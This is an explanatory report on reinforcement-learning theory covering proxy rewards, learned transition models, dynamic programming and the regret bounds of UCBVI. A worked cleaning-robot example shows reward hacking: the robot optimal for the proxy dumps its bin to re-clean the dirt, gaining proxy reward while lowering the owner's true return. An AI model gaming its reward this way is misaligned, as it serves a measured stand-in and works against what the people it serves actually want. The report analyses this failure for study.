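# Optimising a Proxy Reward with a Learned or Unknown Transition Model: Guarantees and Failures

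## What is a proxy reward, and what is a transition model?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical description of a problem in which an agent (a program or machine) makes a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the usual framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

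Every Markov decision process (MDP) has a transition model and a reward. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and its task is to make the total large. Textbook exercises specify both, but in practice a designer has to write the reward. The result is called a proxy reward when it is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, as it usually is. The agent usually has to estimate the transition model from experience, so its model is a stand-in too. The agent can fail because the reward is wrong, because the model is wrong, or because the two errors combine.

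### The cleaning robot

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) propose judging a floor-vacuuming agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for", because a clever agent could bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again.

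A simpler version of that agent, with one room and three decisions, is enough to define every term the subject needs. The room is either dirty or clean, and it starts dirty. The robot can clean or wait when the room is dirty, and it can wait or empty its bin onto the floor when the room is clean.

| State | Action | Next state | Proxy reward r | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | cleaning | clean with probability 0.9, dirty with 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
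| dirty | waiting | dirty | 0 | 0 |
| clean | emptying the bin | dirty | −0.1 | 0 |
| clean | waiting | clean | 0 | 1 |

A state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Two states are enough here only because the bin never runs out of dust. If it could run out, the state would also have to record how full the bin was.

The third column gives the transition model, P(s'|s,a), which is the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s. For example, P(clean | dirty, cleaning) = 0.9. These probabilities depend on the present state and action and not on how the robot got there, which is what "Markov" means. The unreliable cleaning also has a precedent in the exercises for Russell and Norvig's textbook, AIMA, which include a vacuum cleaner whose suction fails a quarter of the time.

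The horizon H is the number of decisions in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The robot has H = 3. Tasks with no fixed end usually use a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by g^t. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the total reward finite when the task could go on for ever, and favours getting things done sooner. With g = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − g as the chance that the task ends at the next step. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − g) the effective horizon, because it sets the time scale over which rewards still matter. For g = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. The robot needs no discount because it stops after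 three decisions.

In the two remaining columns, the proxy reward r gives 1 for each successful cleaning and subtracts 0.1 each time the robot empties its bin. The true reward R gives 1 for each step that ends with a clean room. It follows the fix that Russell and Norvig suggest in the later edition, which is one point for each clean square at each time step. The 0.1 penalty represents a different fix. The University of Washington's lecture slides on the same vacuum agent, *Agents* (2022), include a question for students about whether to add a large penalty for dumping dirt. The robot's designer foresaw the trick and added a small penalty.

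Both columns give expected rewards, averaged over what may happen next, so the 0.9 in the top row depends partly on the transition model. A robot with a bad estimate of how often cleaning works would compute the wrong expected reward even from a correctly written reward rule.

### Policies, values and visit counts

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. With a finite horizon, the rule may also depend on the time step, since an action that is useful with two steps left may be pointless on the last. A sensible owner would want the robot to clean when the room is dirty and wait when it is clean, which we call the tidy policy.

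The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and it varies by chance. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given state. Under the tidy policy, the room is dirty at the start of step 1 with probability 1, at the start of step 2 with probability 0.1, and at the start of step 3 with probability 0.01. Each cleaning earns 0.9 on average under the proxy, so the policy's value is 0.9 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01) = 0.999.

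The number in brackets, 1.11, is a visit count: how often, in expectation, a policy takes a given action in a given state over the whole episode. In symbols,

n(s,a) = Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … + Pr(s_H = s, a_H = a).

Chen and colleagues work with the separate terms of this sum and call them occupancy distributions. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the value of a policy from its starting state is

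V = Σ r(s,a) × n(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The tidy policy cleans a dirty room 1.11 times and waits in a clean room 0.9 + 0.99 = 1.89 times, which makes three decisions in all. Under the true reward its value is 0.9 × 1.11 + 1 × 1.89 = 2.889, out of a possible 3.

The formula separates the two parts of the problem. Once the table of expected rewards is fixed, the transition model affects the value only through the visit counts, and the reward only supplies the weights. A designer who writes the wrong reward puts wrong weights on correct counts, whereas an agent with a wrong model predicts the wrong counts, which in general no choice of weights can correct.

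The action value, usually written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the robot waits at the first step and is tidy from then on. Under the proxy, waiting has an action value of 0.99, against 0.999 for cleaning at once. Under the true reward, the values are 1.89 and 2.889. The two rewards therefore disagree about how much delay matters, even though the robot empties no bin in this example. Waiting lowers the proxy return by only 0.009, because the proxy counts cleanings, but lowers the true return by 0.999, because the true reward counts time spent clean.

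### Why designers write proxies

The vacuum cleaner's proxy is the weight of the dirt in its bag because, as Russell and Norvig note in the same footnote, that is easier to measure than how clean the floor is. A designer needs a reward that a sensor or a few lines of code can compute at every step, but there is often no such sensor for what the designer cares about.

Other goals are hard to state, let alone measure. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes the reward with lawns and paths in mind and never thinks of lava, so a robot that meets some will drive straight through it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer likewise knows the true reward only implicitly, and the robot has no access to it. Marklund, Infanger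 and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and assume human preferences are too complex to codify exactly. They add that if a designer conveys their wishes in a k-bit message, a proxy built from that message can contain at most k bits of information about the true reward.

Designers sometimes deliberately choose a proxy that differs from the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and others, who found that an agent with limited abilities may do better by the designer's own standard when it pursues a somewhat different reward. Problems arise when a proxy differs from the true reward in ways the designer did not intend.

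A true reward may not always exist. Murphy discusses the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal, and notes that its truth depends on what one means by a goal. Some goals do not fit a reward for single steps well. In Murphy's example, an agent in the video game Minecraft is told to shear a sheep for its wool, but one frame of the game may not show whether it has done so. Even when the goal is a clean floor, Russell and Norvig observe that an agent that always does a mediocre job can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. A reward that adds up clean steps gives both the same total. An owner who prefers one to the other has a true reward that differs from the R in the table, but in the robot example R is correct by stipulation.

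In this report, "proxy reward" means a reward that a designer writes by hand. The main alternative is to fit a reward to human judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. Marklund and colleagues describe the usual process, in which people choose between pairs of recorded behaviours, and engineers fit a neural network to predict the choices and derive a reward from it. A fitted reward is also a proxy, but its errors depend on the sample of judgements and on the fit. A handwritten reward has no sampling error, and its flaws come from what the designer left out or measured badly.

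### Known, estimated and absent models

An agent can have one of three relationships to the transition model. In the first, the agent knows the model, as in a board game or a simulator whose code it can read. Finding the best policy then requires only computation. Researchers call this planning.

More often the agent has to estimate the model from data. With a small number of states, it can do this by counting. Its estimate of P(s'|s,a) is the share of recorded trials of action a in state s that ended in s'. If the robot has tried to clean a dirty room 20 times and succeeded 16 times, its learned model puts the success rate at 0.8, while the true model has 0.9. Chen and colleagues describe the standard next step, planning with the learned model as if it were accurate, and call the whole procedure model-based. The agent can reuse the same model when the task changes, without new data.

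An agent can also learn without a transition model, using a model-free method such as Q-learning, which updates estimates of the action values directly after each observed step. This can save a lot of memory. A full model of an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs 10 million probabilities, while a table of action values needs 10,000 entries. However, Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy. A model-free agent avoids errors from a wrong transition model, but its action values are still estimates from limited data, and they estimate the return under whatever reward the designer supplied.

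### Where things can go wrong

Crossing the two kinds of error gives four cases.

| | Transition model right | Transition model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward right** | Only the computation can fail, for instance by stopping too early. | The agent may prefer a policy because its model overrates it (model exploitation). A robot whose model has dirty rooms turning clean by themselves will wait in the dirt. |
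| **Reward wrong** | The agent may raise the proxy return and lower the true return (reward hacking). The robot empties its bin to have something to clean. | Either failure, or both. The errors may add up, or one may hide the other. |

A wrong model can also do quieter damage, when it underrates a good policy and the agent never tries it.

The reward error e is the largest gap between the proxy and true reward over all states and actions. For the robot, e = 1, and this gap occurs when it waits in a clean room, where the proxy reward is 0. The model error d is the largest total variation distance between the learned and true next-state probabilities over all states and actions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With a learned success rate of 0.8, the differences are 0.1 for "clean" and 0.1 for "dirty", so d = 0.1 if the rest of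 the model is right.

Much of the theory covers only one row or one column of the table. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner fully knows the reward from the start, and study how much data it takes to make up for an unknown transition model. They remark that one can often relax this assumption, but they are referring to a learner that does not yet know the reward, not a designer who wrote the wrong one. Marklund and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a proxy, and they treat knowing the environment as a sign that the agent is very capable.

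More experience reduces only one of the two errors. Each time the robot cleans, it sees whether the room became clean, so its estimate of 0.8 will move towards 0.9. But it never observes R, so a thousand more episodes would give it an excellent model of the room and still leave e at exactly 1.

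## What does dynamic programming guarantee when the transition model is known?

An agent that knows the transition model usually plans with dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the early 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he had in mind problems such as scheduling patients at a clinic and deciding when to replace machinery.

The direct approach is to list every policy, compute its value and pick the best. This would work for the robot, which has two actions in each of two states at each of three steps, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the number is 10 to the power 100,000. Bellman attributed this explosion to asking for too much information. It is enough to have a rule for what to do now in the present state, without knowing the whole sequence of decisions in advance. Under his "principle of optimality",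 whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to.

### Backward induction

Backward induction applies this principle by starting at the end of the episode, where the choice is easy, and working back to the start. Let P and r be the transition model and the reward that the designer supplies, and let V(s,k) be the best expected return from state s with k decisions left.

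1. Set V(s,0) = 0 for every state s, because an episode with no decisions left earns nothing more.
2. For k = 1, compute Q(s,a,k) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) × V(s',k−1) for every state s and action a, where the sum runs over all next states s'.
3. Set V(s,k) to the largest Q(s,a,k) in each state, and record the action that attains it.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 for k = 2, then k = 3, and so on up to H.

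The recorded actions form the policy. With k decisions left, the agent takes the action recorded for its current state and k.

The proof that this policy is optimal is by induction on k. The claim is that no policy has an expected reward above V(s,k) from state s with k decisions left, and that the recorded actions have an expected reward of exactly V(s,k). For k = 0 this is true because every policy earns 0.

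Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1, and take any policy whose first action in state s is a. It receives r(s,a) and moves to each next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). From s' its expected return is at most V(s',k−1), so its total expected return is at most Q(s,a,k), which is at most V(s,k). A policy that picks its first action at random gets at most a weighted average of the Q(s,a,k), which cannot exceed the largest of them, V(s,k). The recorded action has the largest Q(s,a,k), and by assumption the recorded actions that follow it achieve V(s',k−1) in every next state, so the recorded policy achieves V(s,k). The claim therefore holds for k, and repeating this argument H times proves it for every state and every step of the episode.

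The proof depends on the Markov property. Without it, a policy that remembered the whole episode could do better. The proof also requires the return to be a sum of rewards, so that the first reward can be separated from the rest, and "best" to mean having the highest average return. Bellman pointed out that when outcomes depend on chance, maximising the return is generally meaningless until people agree on an average to maximise.

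*CertRL* (2020) proves the finite-horizon theorem in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) includes another machine-checked proof. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves the converse, that every policy optimal from all states and steps satisfies the backward recursion, so a planner that keeps track of ties will find all such policies.

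The recorded action for a state can change with k, because giving up reward now for more reward later is worthwhile only if later steps remain. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this dependence on k as the general case for finite horizons.

With S states and A actions, line 2 needs one multiplication for each combination of state, action and next state, or S² × A multiplications. The procedure runs line 2 H times, so the total is of order H × S² × A. For the robot, that is 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 multiplications. For the problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it is a billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

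### The robot's optimal plan

Here is the whole computation for the cleaning robot under the proxy reward. Each entry is Q(s,a,k), and the larger of the two entries for a room is V(s,k).

| Decisions left | Dirty room, cleaning | Dirty room, waiting | Clean room, emptying the bin | Clean room, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.9 | −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 | 0 |
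| 3 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 1.719 | 0.99 | −0.1 + 0.99 = 0.89 | 0.8 |

With one decision left, the optimal values are 0.9 for a dirty room and 0 for a clean one. With two left, they are 0.99 and 0.8, and with three, 1.719 and 0.89. In a dirty room the robot should always clean. In a clean room it should wait if this is its last decision and otherwise empty its bin onto the floor. Emptying the bin incurs a penalty of 0.1, but the robot then has time to clean up the mess and collect another 0.9.

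Starting from a dirty room, the robot cleans, empties the bin and cleans again. If the first cleaning fails (one time in ten), it has to clean again at the second step, and if that works, it waits at the third.

The visit counts show what the owner gets. The robot expects to clean 1 time at the first step, 0.1 times at the second and 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 times at the third, for a total of 2.01. It empties the bin 0.9 times and waits in a clean room 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times. The two values are:

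- proxy: 0.9 × 2.01 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.719
- true: 0.9 × 2.01 + 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.09 = 1.899

The tidy policy's values were 0.999 and 2.889, so choosing the other plan raises the robot's proxy return by 0.72 and lowers its owner's true return by 0.99.

The theorem holds exactly here. None of the 64 policies, and no random mixture of them, earns more than 1.719 under the proxy. Running the same four lines with R in place of r would return the tidy policy and its value of 2.889. Bellman defined an optimal policy as one that is "most advantageous according to some preassigned criterion", and the proof takes both that criterion and the transition model as given. With a wrong model, the same lines would return the best policy for that model, which may not be the best policy for the real room.

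A bigger penalty could have fixed this, but the size needed depends on the horizon. With three decisions, the robot stops emptying its bin once the penalty exceeds 0.9, because a single attempt at cleaning earns only 0.9 on average. With four decisions, a penalty of 0.95 is too small. If the first cleaning works, the robot can empty the bin and still have two attempts at cleaning, which together earn 0.99 on average, so dumping the dirt increases its expected reward. A designer who tested this penalty only on three-step episodes would have missed the problem. A penalty of 1 is enough at any horizon, since each emptying leads to at most one successful cleaning.

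### Value iteration

Many tasks have no last step from which to work backwards. Bellman called a process with unlimited stages "fictitious" but mathematically useful. In *A Markovian decision process* (1957), he studied how a recurrence of this kind behaves in the long run, in connection with an equipment replacement problem.

With a discount factor g, one sweep of value iteration replaces every entry in a table of values V by

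(TV)(s) = the largest, over actions a, of r(s,a) + g × Σ P(s'|s,a) × V(s').

The Bellman operator T is line 2 of backward induction with a discount added. Applying T k times to a table of zeros gives the best discounted return for a task that stops after k decisions. The optimal values V* for the endless task are those that T leaves unchanged.

Value iteration converges because each sweep shrinks errors. Suppose two tables V and W differ by at most D in any state. For each action, the formula averages both tables with the same weights, so the two averages also differ by at most D, and discounting reduces that to gD. Since each action's value under V is within gD of its value under W, the largest values are also within gD of each other. After the sweep, the tables differ by at most gD.

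A sweep leaves V* unchanged, so taking W = V* shows that each sweep multiplies the error of V by at most g. After k sweeps, the error is at most g^k times its initial value. The same argument shows that V* is the only function a sweep leaves unchanged, because a sweep would have to bring two such functions closer together without changing either.

Chen and colleagues derive from this that (1/(1 − g)) × ln(initial error / target error) sweeps are always enough. This number does not depend on the number of states, although the computation per sweep does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and g = 0.9, no value exceeds 10, and starting from zeros, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 after 44 sweeps. With g = 0.99, values can reach 100, and the same accuracy takes up to 688 sweeps.

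The table follows the cleaning robot, now with no last step and g = 0.9, as it plans for the proxy.

| Sweeps | Value, dirty | Value, clean | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.525 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 3.972 |
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.710 | 3.544 |
| 3 | 1.563 | 0.783 | 3.189 |
| limit | 4.525 | 3.972 | 0 |

The third sweep cuts the error by exactly the factor 0.9, so the general rate cannot be improved.

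The policy settles much sooner than the values. A robot that uses the row of zeros chooses actions by their immediate reward alone. It cleans when the room is dirty and waits when the room is clean, because emptying the bin reduces the immediate reward by 0.1. After one sweep, the estimated value of a dirty room is 0.9, and from then on the robot empties the bin whenever the room is clean. This second policy is optimal for the proxy, but by the true reward it is worth 4.97 from a dirty room, about half the first policy's 9.89.

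A planner can generally stop after finitely many sweeps with an exactly optimal policy, because it only has to distinguish between finitely many policies. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* bounds the time this takes by a polynomial in the size of the problem's description and 1/(1 − g). It then uses that result to solve discounted tasks with a very long finite horizon H in time that grows with log H, whereas backward induction takes time proportional to H. The speedup is largest when H is large and g is not very close to 1.

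### Howard's policy iteration

Howard (1960) covers value iteration in one chapter of his book and presents his own method, policy iteration, in the next. Howard (2002) recalled that policy iteration grew out of his work on the catalogue business of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. The optimal policy was predicted to raise the business's profitability by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. A trial on selected customers confirmed the policy, and when the company extended it to all customers, the results closely matched the predictions. The work led Howard to suspect that one could find the best policy directly, without value iteration, and he spent about six months working out how. He couldn't publish the Sears example at the time because the work was proprietary.

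Policy iteration starts with any policy and computes its exact values by solving a set of linear equations. It then switches to the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Bellman had already argued that it might be wiser to approximate policies than values, since people want policies and the returns then never get worse from one round to the next. There are finitely many policies, so the process must end at an optimal one.

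Policy iteration can work correctly and still discard the right policy. Suppose the robot's owner starts it from the tidy policy, which is the right one, with the proxy reward and g = 0.9. The tidy policy's values are 0.989 for a dirty room and 0 for a clean one. In a clean room, emptying the bin is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.989 = 0.79 and waiting is worth 0, so the first round replaces waiting with emptying. The second round finds nothing more to improve.

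### How the number of states grows

Dynamic programming avoids listing all policies, but it still has to list all states, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A house with 30 rooms, each dirty or clean, has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states, not counting the robot's position. In general, one sweep takes one multiplication per action for every ordered pair of states. Here that is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ multiplications for each action, which would take more than 36 years at a billion per second.

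Structure in the problem can reduce the computation. If cleaning a room affects only that room, each action leads to at most two next states and the planner can skip the rest. With a billion states, a sweep then takes a few billion operations per action, which is feasible. But each additional room doubles the number of states, and with 60 rooms there are about 10¹⁸, too many even to store a value for each.

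For problems of that size, planners replace the table with an approximation, such as a neural network that computes a value from a description of the state. The exact guarantee then no longer holds, and the guarantee that remains depends on how much errors in the values can worsen the policy.

### Acting on approximate values

A policy is greedy with respect to a table of values if it always takes the action that looks best one step ahead according to the table. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves that if every value in the table is within x of the optimal value, the greedy policy's expected return from any state is at most 2gx/(1 − g) below optimal, where g is the discount factor. This tightens an earlier bound by Bertsekas by a factor of g.

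To prove the bound, let L be the most value the greedy policy loses from any state, relative to the optimal policy. In the state where it loses L, the greedy action's estimated value is at least as high as the optimal action's. The estimates can be too high by at most x for the states that follow the greedy action and too low by at most x for those that follow the optimal one, and both errors are discounted by g. So choosing the greedy action loses at most 2gx at this step. From the next state on, the policy loses at most L again, which is discounted to gL. Hence L ≤ 2gx + gL, and solving for L gives the bound.

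With g = 0.9 and x = 0.1, the bound is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.8. With g = 0.99 it is 19.8, which is 198 times x, the error in the values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the factor of 198 as its example and calls the bound pessimistic but finite.

The bound is pessimistic for most problems, but a small example attains it. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can stay where it is for a reward of −0.18 per step, or leave for good with a reward of 0. The optimal value is 0 in both states, since the agent can leave at once. Now let the estimated values be 0.1 too high for the starting state and 0.1 too low for the state after leaving. Staying appears to be worth −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, and leaving 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of staying, the same error of 0.1 keeps it there at every step, and its total discounted loss is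 0.18/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8.

In practice x is unknown, because computing it requires the optimal values, so Singh and Yee give a version that uses only what the planner can observe. If one more sweep would change no value by more than c, then x is at most c/(1 − g). For example, with g = 0.9, x is at most 0.1 once another sweep would change no value by more than 0.01.

Singh and Yee cautioned that a policy with a small loss can still fail the task completely. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and g = 0.9. Reaching the goal is then worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, from the start, so a policy that never gets there loses only 0.005, far inside the bound of 1.8. They also noted that there were few guarantees that approximation methods would produce a small x, and that researchers had informally reported how hard it could be to get these methods to work.

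The theorem assumes that the planner has the right rewards. A corollary also allows the rewards to be wrong by up to e, and the bound becomes (2gx + 2e)/(1 − g). For the cleaning robot e = 1, so with g = 0.9 the bound is at least 20 even if the value table is perfect for the true reward. The true return cannot exceed 10, so the bound rules out nothing in this case.

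## How do the guarantees change when the model must be learned?

When an agent estimates its transition model from experience, the proofs for backward induction and value iteration hold only for the learned model. The resulting policy's performance in the real environment depends on the model error d, which depends on how much data the agent has and how it collected them.

### The simulation lemma

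Kearns and Singh introduced the standard result on model error in 2002, in work on efficient exploration. Their simulation lemma compares the value of one fixed policy in two MDPs that share the same states, actions and horizon. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two reward tables differ by at most e for any state and action, and the two transition models differ by at most d. Then the policy's two values differ by at most

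He + dH(H − 1)/2.

To prove this, let G(k) be the largest gap between the two values, over all states, with k decisions left. G(0) = 0, because an episode with no decisions left earns nothing in either model. With k decisions left, the gap has three sources:

1. The immediate rewards differ by at most e.
2. The models disagree about where a share d of the probability goes, at most. The value of the next state lies between 0 and k − 1, so sending that share to the wrong states changes the average by at most d(k − 1).
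3. Even where the models agree on the next state, its two values can differ by G(k − 1).

So G(k) ≤ G(k − 1) + e + d(k − 1). Adding this up from k = 1 to H gives the lemma, because 0 + 1 + … + (H − 1) = H(H − 1)/2.

The loss in return from reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, while the loss from model errors grows with its square, because a wrong transition can affect every step that follows. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) concludes that reward error is mild compared with model error, but that comparison is fair only when the two errors are equally small.

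Kearns and Singh limited the error in each single probability, and later authors replaced this with a limit on the total error in the distribution. The difference matters when there are many states. With 1,000 possible next states, an error of 0.0001 in each probability can add up to d = 0.05.

The cleaning robot's learned success rate is 0.8 and the true rate is 0.9, so d = 0.1. The expected reward for cleaning is also 0.8 in the learned table and 0.9 in the true one, so e = 0.1. This e comes from the robot's estimate, not from the designer. With H = 3, the bound is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Under the true reward, the tidy policy is worth 2.889 in the true model and 2.752 in the learned one, a gap of 0.137. The gap is smaller than the bound because a robot that fails to clean can try again at the next step, whereas the lemma must also hold when later steps cannot make up for a mistake.

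### The tight form of the lemma

For long horizons, the original bound can exceed the largest possible return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the way the proof adds up errors in probability. Suppose the policy runs in both models side by side, and the two runs are kept in the same state for as long as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most d, so after t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − d)^t. The original proof adds the full d at every step, even for runs that have already separated, so over a long episode the probabilities add up to more than 1.

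Lobel and Parr count each separation once. While the runs are together, their rewards differ by at most e, and once apart, by at most 1. The expected gap after t steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − e)(1 − d)^t, and adding this up over the episode gives

H − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − d)^H)/d.

With e = 0 and d = 0.05, the two forms compare as follows.

| Horizon | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
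|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 100 | 247.5 | 80.1 |

A two-state example attains the tight bound. In the true model, the agent always stays in its starting state, and one state gives a reward of 1 per step while the other gives none. The learned model differs only in the rewarding state, where the reward is 1 − e and the agent moves to the other state with probability d at each step. An agent that starts in the rewarding state earns H in the true model. The learned model predicts 1 − e at the first step, (1 − e)(1 − d) at the second, and so on, and this total falls short of H by exactly the bound. No better proof could lower the 80.1, because a model that misplaces 5 per cent of the probability at each step can be wrong by about 80 per cent of the return over 100 steps.

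The same argument works with a discount factor g. When e = 0, the original bound is gd/(1 − g)². For g = 0.99 and d = 0.05 this is 495, although no value can exceed 100. The tight bound, 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − d)), is 83.2. Lobel and Parr interpret the model error as extra discounting. In their example, using the learned model reduces the computed value of the rewarding state by as much as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.94 in the correct model would.

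### Planning in the wrong model

The lemma compares one policy's value in two models, but a planning agent has to choose a policy, and it picks the one with the highest value in its learned model. Its loss is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the chosen one, both measured in the true model.

Let B be the lemma's bound. The truly best policy's value in the learned model is at most B below its true value. The chosen policy's value in the learned model is at least as high as the best policy's, since the planner chose it, and its true value is at most B lower. The total loss is therefore at most 2B. The worst case occurs when the best policy's value in the learned model is too low by B and the chosen policy's is too high by B.

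For H = 10 and d = 0.05, the tight form limits the loss to 3.95 out of 10. For H = 100, the limit is 160, which exceeds the largest possible return of 100, so the agent has no guarantee. The original form shows more simply how accurate a model has to be. With e = 0, the loss is at most d(H − 1) as a share of the largest possible return. To keep this bound to a tenth, d must be at most about 0.011 for 10 steps and 0.001 for 100. A planner with a poor model may therefore do better to plan fewer steps ahead.

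The robot again does better than its bound. With the learned rate of 0.8, backward induction still returns the tidy policy for the true reward and the bin-emptying plan for the proxy, as it did with 0.9, so the model error does not reduce the return under either reward.

### How much data does planning need?

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of collecting data. With a simulator, the agent can sample any action in any state any number of times. An online learner has to act in the environment, so it can only sample the states it reaches. With a fixed dataset, the agent can only use data that somebody else recorded.

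The simulator is the simplest case. Suppose there are S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 decisions, and the planner may lose at most 1 out of a possible 10. One approach is to sample until d falls to 1/90, which is small enough for the simulation lemma to guarantee this. After n trials of an action in a given state, the observed frequencies are on average within ½√(S/n) of the true probabilities. Reaching 1/90 therefore takes about 200,000 trials for each of the 400 state-action pairs, or 81 million transitions in total.

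Most of that effort is unnecessary. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the fact that a planner needs only the average value of the next state, not the separate probabilities. That average is one number instead of 100, and n trials estimate it to within about H/(2√n), regardless of the number of states. Over H steps these errors add up to H²/(2√n), and 10,000 trials per pair reduce the total to 0.5, half the permitted loss.

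They also use the fact that the variances of the next-state values, added up over an episode, cannot exceed the variance of the return. The errors then grow with H to the power 1.5 instead of 2, and about 1,000 trials per pair, or 400,000 transitions, are enough. These figures ignore logarithms and other complications, but the order of magnitude is right. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that, on the hardest problems, any method with a simulator needs on the order of SA/((1 − g)³q²) samples to come within q of optimal. For g = 0.9 and q = 1, that is also 400,000.

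A fixed dataset may never give such accuracy, however large it is. If the robot's owner never let it empty its bin, its logs contain no information about what emptying does. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by an independent researcher, Steier (2025) describes a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the states a good policy would visit. The larger the coefficient, the more data are needed. When it is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the recorded behaviour without further assumptions. The usual precaution is pessimism about whatever the data leave out.

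### Optimism and UCBVI

An online learner chooses what to sample, so planning with its current best estimates can leave their errors uncorrected. Suppose the robot's first attempt at cleaning fails, which happens one time in ten. Its estimate of the success rate is now 0, so cleaning looks no better than waiting. If it waits from then on, it never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

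Adding random actions does not reliably help. If an agent has two actions to choose from at each step, and the only reward lies at the end of a particular sequence of 20 actions, acting at random finds it about once in a million episodes. Azar and colleagues note that an agent using such undirected exploration can take exponentially long to learn.

Most algorithms with good guarantees instead rely on optimism, giving each action the highest value consistent with the data. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses a crude form of this. Until the agent has tried an action in a state a set number of times, R-MAX models that action as giving the maximum reward and leaving the state unchanged, which would let the agent collect that reward forever.

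Azar and colleagues' algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), makes the optimism fade gradually. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It counts how often each action has led from each state to each next state, and uses the shares as the learned model.
2. It adds a bonus of 7HL/√n to the reward of each pair of state and action, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that pair. L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of states, actions and steps.
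3. It runs backward induction with the learned model and the raised rewards. No value may exceed H, and any pair the agent has never tried gets H.
4. The agent follows the resulting policy for one episode and records what happens.

A bonus keeps the unlucky robot from giving up on cleaning. To keep the numbers small, let the bonus be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has tried the action. On the last step of an episode, cleaning is worth 0 + 1 = 1 after one failed attempt, while waiting in the dirt is worth 0 + 0.33 = 0.33 after nine tries. So the robot cleans again, and the success rate in its model soon rises.

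Azar and colleagues choose the bonuses so that, with high probability, every computed value is at least the true optimal value. The loss in an episode is then at most the amount by which the algorithm overestimated the value of the policy it followed. That amount comes from the bonuses on the state-action pairs the agent visited, plus estimation errors of similar size. So the agent can lose a lot in an episode only if it visits pairs with large bonuses, and each visit to a pair shrinks its bonus.

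If we leave out L and the constants, the nth visit to a pair adds about H/√n to the regret, and N visits add at most 2H√N. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the HK steps of K episodes are spread evenly among them, which gives 2H√(SA × HK). Regret therefore grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

A second version of UCBVI replaces H in the bonus with a quantity based on the estimated variance of the next state's value. An action then gets a smaller bonus if its possible next states have similar values. This reduces the regret by a factor of about √H when K is large.

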